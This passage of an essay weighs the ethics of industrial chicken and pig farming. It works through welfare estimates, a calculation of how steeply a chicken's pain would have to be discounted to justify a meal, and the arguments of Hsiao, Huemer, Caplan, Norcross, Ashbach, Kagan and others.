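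The arithmetic is right for a barn stocked at 39 kg per square metre, and a farmer with a large debt has good reason to worry. The organisations also complained that the European Commission had asked EFSA only about welfare. This is a fair complaint about policy, since a government must consider costs too, but it isn't evidence that EFSA's experts were wrong about what chickens need.

Producers can also argue that intensive farming uses resources efficiently. Fast-growing birds need less feed, and therefore less cropland, for each kilogram of meat. *The 'sustainability gap' of US broiler chicken production* (2022) estimates that switching to slower-growing breeds without eating less chicken would require more birds and more land. Faunalytics' *The Unintended Consequences Of Slow-Growing Chickens* summarises another American model, in which slower-growing birds had 75% less disabling pain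 in one scenario but spent longer on farms. Indoor farms also protect animals from predators and bad weather, and make it easier to keep out infections carried by wild birds. However, a disease that gets in can spread quickly through a crowded barn.

These are serious arguments against changing breeds while producing as much chicken as before, but weaker ones against eating less chicken, because growing beans or grain for people to eat usually takes less land than growing feed for birds.

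## Whether higher standing could justify the industry

Most people who eat meat think humans have a higher moral standing than chickens and pigs. Even if they are right, the size of the difference matters, because a small one might not justify what industrial farms do to these animals.

### Three ways of putting humans first

The claim that humans matter more than animals can mean at least three things:

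- Animals count for nothing, so people never have to justify making them suffer.
- Animals count, but any human interest outweighs any amount of animal suffering. Philosophers call this lexical priority, because it works like the order of words in a dictionary, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same.
- Animals count at a discount. A pig's pain matters less than the same pain in a human, but enough of it can outweigh a human interest.

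If animals count for nothing, or if any human interest outweighs any animal interest, industrial farming needs little further defence, since somebody always enjoys the meat or saves money on it. But the second view, called lexical priority, is very hard to believe. Suppose a man leaves his dog in a hot car because he doesn't want to miss the start of a film. Nearly everyone would say that he wronged the dog, even though he has an interest in seeing the whole film.

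People who defend putting humans first usually choose examples in which more is at stake for the human than the taste of meat. In a reply to Michael Huemer's *The Conscience of a Human Being* (2020), the philosopher Aeon Skoble says he would kill three dogs to save a child they were attacking, and would expect severe criticism if he didn't. He is surely right, but his example shows only that a child's life outweighs the lives of three dogs. The pleasure of eating chicken might still not outweigh the weeks of lameness the bird suffers.

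Most meat-eaters seem to hold some version of the discount view. DeGrazia (2009) argues in *Moral Vegetarianism from a Very Broad Basis* that even they should accept a qualified vegetarianism. He assumes only that sentient animals have some moral status, not that they have rights or deserve equal consideration. Whether such an argument succeeds depends on how large the discount is.

### Is industrial farming cruel?

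Hsiao, who holds that animals have no moral standing, defended the industry in a 2017 article, *Industrial Farming Is Not Cruel to Animals*. Puryear and colleagues quote his definition of a cruel act as one that reveals a corrupt character, or that corrupts someone's character and so makes that person more likely to mistreat humans. Hsiao thinks many people can confine, castrate and slaughter animals without becoming corrupt, and says someone could work in a slaughterhouse all his life and have nothing wrong with his character. He concludes that industrial farming is not inherently cruel, though it may be cruel when the work corrupts the person doing it.

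Hsiao is right that slaughterhouse workers need not be bad people, but his definition of cruelty is hard to accept. Puryear and colleagues imagine a man who beats a stray dog with a baseball bat for fun. The man distinguishes so sharply between animals and humans that the beating never makes him more likely to hurt a person, but he is obviously cruel. Hsiao could say that the beating reveals a character that was already corrupt. But if animals don't matter morally, it is unclear why enjoying the beating would be corrupt. The definition is also too broad, since taking a bribe can corrupt someone without being cruel.

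Puryear and colleagues prefer Regan's distinction between sadistic cruelty, which is making someone suffer for the sake of the suffering, and brutal cruelty, which is causing great suffering with callous indifference to how bad it is. They agree with Hsiao that industrial farming is not *inherently* cruel in either sense, since people who needed it to survive might run such farms with deep regret. But an act that isn't inherently cruel can be cruel in some circumstances, as tightening a vice is when somebody's hand is in it. They argue that industrial farming is cruel in present circumstances because most people can eat well without it. Some of those involved may be ignorant rather than indifferent, but a practice can be wrong without being cruel, and most arguments against the industry don't include any claim about cruelty.

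Puryear had already found a problem in Hsiao's 2015 article, where Hsiao described cruelty as inflicting needless or excessive suffering, or suffering for its own sake. Hsiao also granted, for the sake of argument, that people don't need meat for nutrition. If they don't, the suffering is needless, and meat production is cruel by his own description. Hsiao could reply that suffering is needless only if it does nothing to help produce the meat. Kicking a sow would then be cruel, but keeping her in a narrow stall to save money would not. But on that reading, no suffering is needless as long as somebody profits from it.

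### A calculation for one chicken meal

On the discount view, we can estimate how steep the discount would have to be to justify the industry. Let *w* be the weight of a chicken's suffering compared with the same suffering in a human. If *w* is 1/100, a hundred hours of a chicken's pain count as much as one hour of the same pain in a human.

The Welfare Footprint Institute's estimates imply that a typical fast-growing broiler experiences about 50 hours of disabling pain, the level that prevents nearly all enjoyment. Suppose that the bird provides eight meals of 150 grams each. We also need to know how much the meal is worth to the person who eats it. Suppose that Ruth would be willing to go through one hour of disabling pain herself in return for having chicken instead of beans at twenty meals. The sum is then:

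1. Each meal costs the chicken 50 ÷ 8 = 6.25 hours of disabling pain.
2. Each meal is worth enough to Ruth to make up for 1 ÷ 20 = 0.05 hours of disabling pain in a human.
3. The meal outweighs the chicken's pain if 6.25 × *w* is less than 0.05.
4. So *w* must be less than 0.008, or 1/125.

The twenty meals and the eight portions are assumptions, and the 50 hours is a rough estimate. The table changes one assumption at a time.

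| Assumption | The meal outweighs the pain if *w* is below |
|---|---|
| As above | 1/125 |
| Ruth would accept an hour of pain for only 2 chicken meals | about 1/12 |
| Ruth would want 200 chicken meals | 1/1,250 |
| We add the bird's 330 hours of hurtful pain, at a tenth of the weight of disabling pain | about 1/210 |
| The bird's pleasures make up for half of its disabling pain | about 1/60 |
| The bird grows more slowly on a better farm and has 17 hours of disabling pain | about 1/40 |

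Someone who thinks human pain counts ten times as much as a chicken's cannot justify the meal in any row of the table, while a factor of a thousand would justify it in every row but one. A defender of the meal therefore has to believe that a chicken's pain counts for far less than a human's, not just that humans matter more.

The value of the meal makes the most difference. In *A Limited Defense of Factory Farming* (2022), discussed below, the political scientist Jonathan Ashbach complains that critics treat the need for meat as a yes-or-no question, when giving it up burdens some people much more than others. Shopping and cooking take more effort, guests may seem rude when they refuse a meal, and a person with an upset stomach may find chicken soup easier to eat than anything else. These burdens could move someone towards the second line of the table, while a person who likes bean curry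 almost as much as chicken curry belongs nearer the third.

Ashbach also says that critics overlook the combined pleasure of hundreds of millions of people. But more people eating chicken means more chickens in pain, so the balance of pleasure against pain for each meal stays the same.

We can do a similar sum for money. Schuck-Paim, Alonso and colleagues (2025), in *The Welfare Footprint Framework can help balance animal welfare with other food system priorities*, estimate what slower-growing breeds would cost and how much intense pain they would prevent. Poultry World's *Are higher-welfare systems really too costly or inefficient?* reports that they would prevent 15 to 100 hours of it per bird for about a dollar more per kilogram of meat, or 15 cents a meal. If Ruth would pay $20 to avoid an hour of intense pain, her saving outweighs the chicken's extra pain only if *w* is below 1/250 at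 the low estimate, or about 1/1,700 at the high one. If she were so poor that she would pay only $2, the thresholds would be 1/25 and about 1/170.

### How steep could the discount be?

Some people do accept a steep enough discount on animal suffering. Huemer argues that even if animal suffering mattered only a thousandth as much as human suffering, factory farming would still be among the world's most serious problems. On his figure of 74 billion animals slaughtered a year, factory farming would then be like treating 74 million humans this way every year. His comparison shows how large the harm is, but it leaves out the benefits to billions of people. At a thousandth, the meal comes out ahead in most lines of the table.

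In *Further Reply to Huemer on the Ethical Treatment of Animals*, the economist Bryan Caplan thinks even a thousandth is "excessive". He says that if cows gave humans no enjoyment, he would sacrifice a million of them to save one being of normal human intelligence. If *w* were one millionth, the meal would outweigh the pain on every line.

Caplan supports his view with an argument about insects. He cites an estimate that American cars kill more than 30 trillion of them a year. People could spare many by driving 10% less, yet even campaigners for animals don't seem to feel obliged to. Caplan infers that they already think it acceptable to cause immense pain for a minor gain if the victims are unintelligent enough. Huemer replies that most people doubt whether insects suffer as cows do. He adds that being hit by a car may hurt an insect less than a natural death would, whereas farm animals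 suffer throughout their lives. Given these differences, someone can consistently disregard the insects that cars kill and still care about farmed chickens.

Huemer then described Caplan's view as a curve showing how bad a pain is at each level of intelligence. The curve is almost flat from insects to cows, rises about a millionfold somewhere between a cow and a typical human, and flattens again so that Einstein's pain counts for little more than anyone else's. Caplan, in *Yet Another Reply to Huemer on the Ethical Treatment of Animals*, agreed that the curve describes his view. Huemer thinks its shape is suspiciously convenient, because the rise comes just after the animals people like to eat and ends before it would justify cleverer humans or aliens in discounting everyone else's pain.

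Caplan answers that he and most people find it self-evident that human well-being matters far more than that of cows. He also points out that people with demanding moral views can always accuse others of bias, as utilitarians do when well-off people keep their surplus money. He is right that a convenient belief may still be true. He suggests that the results might be similar even if moral weight rose in a straight line with intelligence, because cows are so much less intelligent than we are. But a clever person's pain would then also count for more than a slow person's.

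Babies are a more serious problem for Caplan. On his curve, a newborn's pain barely matters. He could appeal instead to the intelligence normal for her species, but Huemer objects that her pain would then be bad because of something other than a feature of her or of the pain.

Huemer suggests that a pain might be worse the more conscious someone is of it, and that less intelligent creatures might be less conscious of theirs. This would at least explain why intelligence could affect how bad a pain is. Caplan doubts that cows are less conscious of pain, since an intelligent creature's thoughts are more likely to wander from it. If Caplan is right, he has given up one of the few good reasons to discount animals' pain, and even if Huemer is right, the discount is unlikely to be anywhere near a millionfold.

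### Fred's puppies

Norcross tests what people believe about animal suffering with an imaginary case. Police find 26 puppies in small wire cages in Fred's basement. Fred mutilates them without anaesthetic and butchers each one at 26 weeks old. At his trial he explains that a car accident left him unable to enjoy chocolate. The remedy is a hormone that puppies' brains produce only after long and severe suffering, and each puppy provides enough for a week. Fred gets no pleasure from their pain and would gladly use a painless method if there were one.

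Norcross expects nearly everyone to condemn Fred, and he finds no morally relevant difference between Fred and people who knowingly buy factory-farmed meat. Paying others to do the work does not excuse them, because we would think no better of Fred if he hired someone. They are also not excused because the animals' suffering is only a side effect of cheap farming. Fred would be just as bad if his method required pouring drain cleaner down the puppies' throats and their pain did nothing to produce the hormone.

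Norcross argues that a person who gives up chicken lowers the expected number of birds raised, though shoppers often say that the industry is too big to be affected by what one person buys. He imagines that the industry cuts production only when 10,000 more people give up chicken, and then raises 250,000 fewer birds a year. Each person has a one in 10,000 chance of triggering the cut, so the expected reduction is 25 birds a year, about the number that person would have eaten. The figures are guesses, but the reasoning works for any threshold if the shopper has no idea how close the next one is.

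Norcross doesn't discuss the difference in the amount of suffering. Fred's puppy suffers for six months to provide a week of chocolate, while the chicken in the calculation has about 50 hours of disabling pain and provides eight meals. But suppose each puppy had only 50 hours of disabling pain and provided enough hormone for eight desserts. Most people would surely still condemn Fred. If they also think chicken is worth the pain it causes, they must discount a chicken's pain much more steeply than a puppy's.

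Puppies may have richer minds than chickens, but it is much less clear that they have richer minds than pigs. Norcross also points out that Fred could not excuse himself by showing that he had chosen unusually stupid and disloyal puppies. People in Britain and the United States feel more sympathy for dogs than for pigs, but this is a fact about those people, not about the animals. It would be strange if Fred could make his conduct acceptable by moving to a country where people cared less about dogs.

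Some readers would rather conclude that torturing puppies for flavour is permissible than that eating factory-farmed meat is wrong. Norcross calls this the Texan's challenge. The position is consistent, but it requires people to give up one of their firmest beliefs about animals to keep believing that eating factory-farmed meat is permissible.

### Ashbach's limited defence

Ashbach, in *A Limited Defense of Factory Farming*, rejects Hsiao's view that only those who can do wrong can be wronged. He thinks industrial farming is acceptable if the overall badness of the animals' lives, perhaps given less weight, is smaller than the benefit to humans. To measure that badness, he subtracts the good things in their lives, such as food, company and being alive, from the bad. He compares their lives with not existing at all, because most farm animals would not exist if nobody ate them. If a chicken's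 life is on the whole worth living, then by this standard farming has done it no overall harm, and even someone who sets *w* at 1 can accept the industry.

Ashbach thinks most farm animals in the United States probably have lives worth living, though he admits this is very hard to judge. He notes that they struggle when facing death, which he concedes may be instinct, and that in videos of beak-trimming and castration they seem less distressed than he expected from written descriptions. The videos are weak evidence, because a few minutes of film can't show what weeks of lameness are like. Estimates of hours in pain don't settle the question either, because they leave out pleasure. But if a broiler spends about half its waking life in hurtful or disabling pain, it would need a great deal of pleasure in the other half for its life to be worth living.

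Even if the animals' lives are worth living, we can question the comparison with not existing. Suppose that Fred bred his puppies himself, treated them well six days a week and hurt them on the seventh. Their lives might be worth living, and they would not have existed without him, but he could have bred them without hurting them.

Huemer (2022), in *On Liberty and Cruelty*, makes a similar point against the economist Walter Block, who argued that farming benefits animals by bringing them into existence. Huemer says that anyone who justifies a harm this way must compare it with the best alternative, which here might be a humane farm. A bank robber cannot excuse himself by saying that he had considered murdering twelve people instead. Huemer also notes that the people American slaveholders bred as slaves would not have existed without slavery. Ashbach holds that different moral rules apply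 to humans and animals, which answers the slavery example but not the point about alternatives.

Ashbach partly accepts that point, since he supports any reform that helps animals more than it costs humans. He thinks the condition of broilers is so bad that some improvements must be worthwhile, and he advises people to avoid veal, buy cage-free eggs and choose pork or beef over chicken. His principle also strongly supports slower-growing breeds if they prevent at least 15 hours of intense pain per bird for a dollar a kilogram. To reject that case, he would have to discount the birds' pain steeply, and he doesn't say how much he discounts it.

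He does find it more plausible when the pain is severe. Slapping a man seems to him little worse than slapping a horse hard enough to cause equal pain, but severe burns seem significantly worse in a man than in a pig. A simpler explanation may be that the burned man suffers more harm, since he may also lose his job and dread being seen. If so, we needn't say that the same pain counts for less in the pig.

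### Using others merely as means

The calculation treats pain and pleasure as amounts to be traded against each other. Few people think such trades are always permissible with humans. It would be wrong to torture one man to entertain a stadium, even if the crowd's total pleasure outweighed his pain. Kant's ban on using others merely as means explains why. If the ban also protects chickens, it is wrong to raise them in pain for a tastier meal, however low *w* is.

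The ban could also be less strict. Suppose we may use a chicken in a harmful way only if the benefit is at least ten times the harm, after discounting. On the starting assumptions, *w* would then have to be below 1/1,250 instead of 1/125.

Ashbach limits such protections to humans and any other rational species, and weighs only pleasure and pain for animals. In *How to count animals, more or less* (2019), Kagan rejects this division because he thinks these protections depend on capacities that many animals have to some degree, such as setting goals and making choices. So he gives animals rights too, but weaker ones that a smaller benefit can override. For example, it can be permissible to kill a fish to save a human, though killing one human to save another is wrong.

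Kagan also gives different weights to different beings' well-being. One formula he discusses multiplies how well a being's life is going by its moral status, so a chicken with a fiftieth of a person's status would have a *w* of 1/50. One of his arguments for unequal status concerns fairness. Many people think we should give priority to those who are worse off. A mouse has far less well-being than almost any human, so if mice and humans had equal status, we would often have to help the mouse first, which Kagan finds unbelievable.

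In a review of *How to Count Animals, more or less*, the philosopher Jeff Sebo prefers equal status. He thinks our intuitions about a human and a mouse are unreliable because we underestimate animals and have a lot to lose by giving them more weight. That is a good reason for caution, but equal status has a serious drawback, since it means accepting that fairness often favours mice.

A theory like Kagan's seems to imply that clever people have higher status than slow ones. He avoids this with what he calls practical realism, the idea that moral rules must suit the limited minds and motives of those who follow them. People could not cope with endless gradations of status, so he proposes perhaps five or six levels, with all ordinary persons on the same one.

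Kagan calls our treatment of animals "a moral horror of unspeakable proportions" and says that nothing in his book is meant to justify it. This is consistent with his view that people have higher moral standing than animals. Even if a chicken's pain counts only a fiftieth as much as a person's, there is still a strong objection to causing it 50 hours of disabling pain for eight meals.

### Equality among humans and superiority over animals

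Anyone who defends the industry by steeply discounting animals' interests also has to say where the discount begins. In *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status*, Giacomo Floris and Dick Timmer argue that no principled account can both make all persons equal and place them far above every animal.

Suppose that status depends on some capacity scored from 0 to 10, with a threshold at 5. A dolphin scores 4, a three-year-old child 6 and a typical adult 10. There seems to be no good reason to put the threshold at 5 instead of 4 or 6. Many philosophers reply that the line is merely vague. Floris and Timmer answer that vagueness would only require caution about borderline cases. If we have no good reason for where we put the line, crossing it should not make an enormous difference. The child's interests might count twice as much as the dolphin's, but not a thousand times as much. Any large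 difference in status must come from being far from the line.

If an adult counts for far more than a dolphin because the adult is far above the line, the adult also counts for far more than the child. So if the two are equals, neither can count for far more than the dolphin. Floris and Timmer keep the equality of persons and give up the claim that persons count for far more than animals.

The argument works well for dolphins but less well for chickens, because a chicken would score much lower than a dolphin, and Floris and Timmer allow large differences between beings whose scores are far apart. How well it works for pigs depends on how close they come to the line.

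A defender could answer by appealing to a faculty that a being either has or lacks, such as Hsiao's root capacity. Floris and Timmer reply that properties that seem all or nothing depend on other properties, and that it is arbitrary which of those we require. A law of nature explains why water freezes at a definite temperature, but nobody has found a similar explanation of why moral status should jump. Kagan can still say that we need a few broad levels for practical reasons, much as countries need a voting age, but a country can set its voting age at 18 without believing that 17-year-olds matter far less.

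### Painless killing after a good life

The appeal to higher standing is strongest when a farmer gives a pig a good life outdoors and then kills her without pain or fear, and the hours-in-pain calculation doesn't apply in that case. If humans usually lose more by dying and have a stronger claim to life, it might be permissible to kill the pig but not a person. A pig also provides hundreds of meals, so the benefit per death is much larger than with a chicken.

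Ashbach's comparison with not existing is more convincing here too, since the pig has enjoyed months of life that she would not otherwise have had. He considers the philosopher Doran Smolkin's objection that the same reasoning would allow people to have children in order to kill them at 15 for their organs, because the children would have had fifteen good years. Ashbach replies that animals and humans fall under different rules. That may be true, but the example shows that giving someone a good life does not entitle you to end it. The defender therefore has to argue that pigs have no right to life, or only a weak one.

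Philosophers who reject industrial farming disagree about this case. Singer might allow it under strict conditions, but Regan would not. Ashbach reports that DeGrazia thinks it wrong to breed animals for slaughter even when both the animals and humans benefit overall. If animals have rights that a large enough benefit can override, as Kagan believes, the answer depends on how much the pig loses and how much the meat matters to the people who eat it.

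A reasonable person could therefore conclude that humans may kill a pig who has lived well. This defence is available to Diamond's friend who raised his own pigs, but not to a company that sends six-week-old chickens to slaughter when some can hardly walk.
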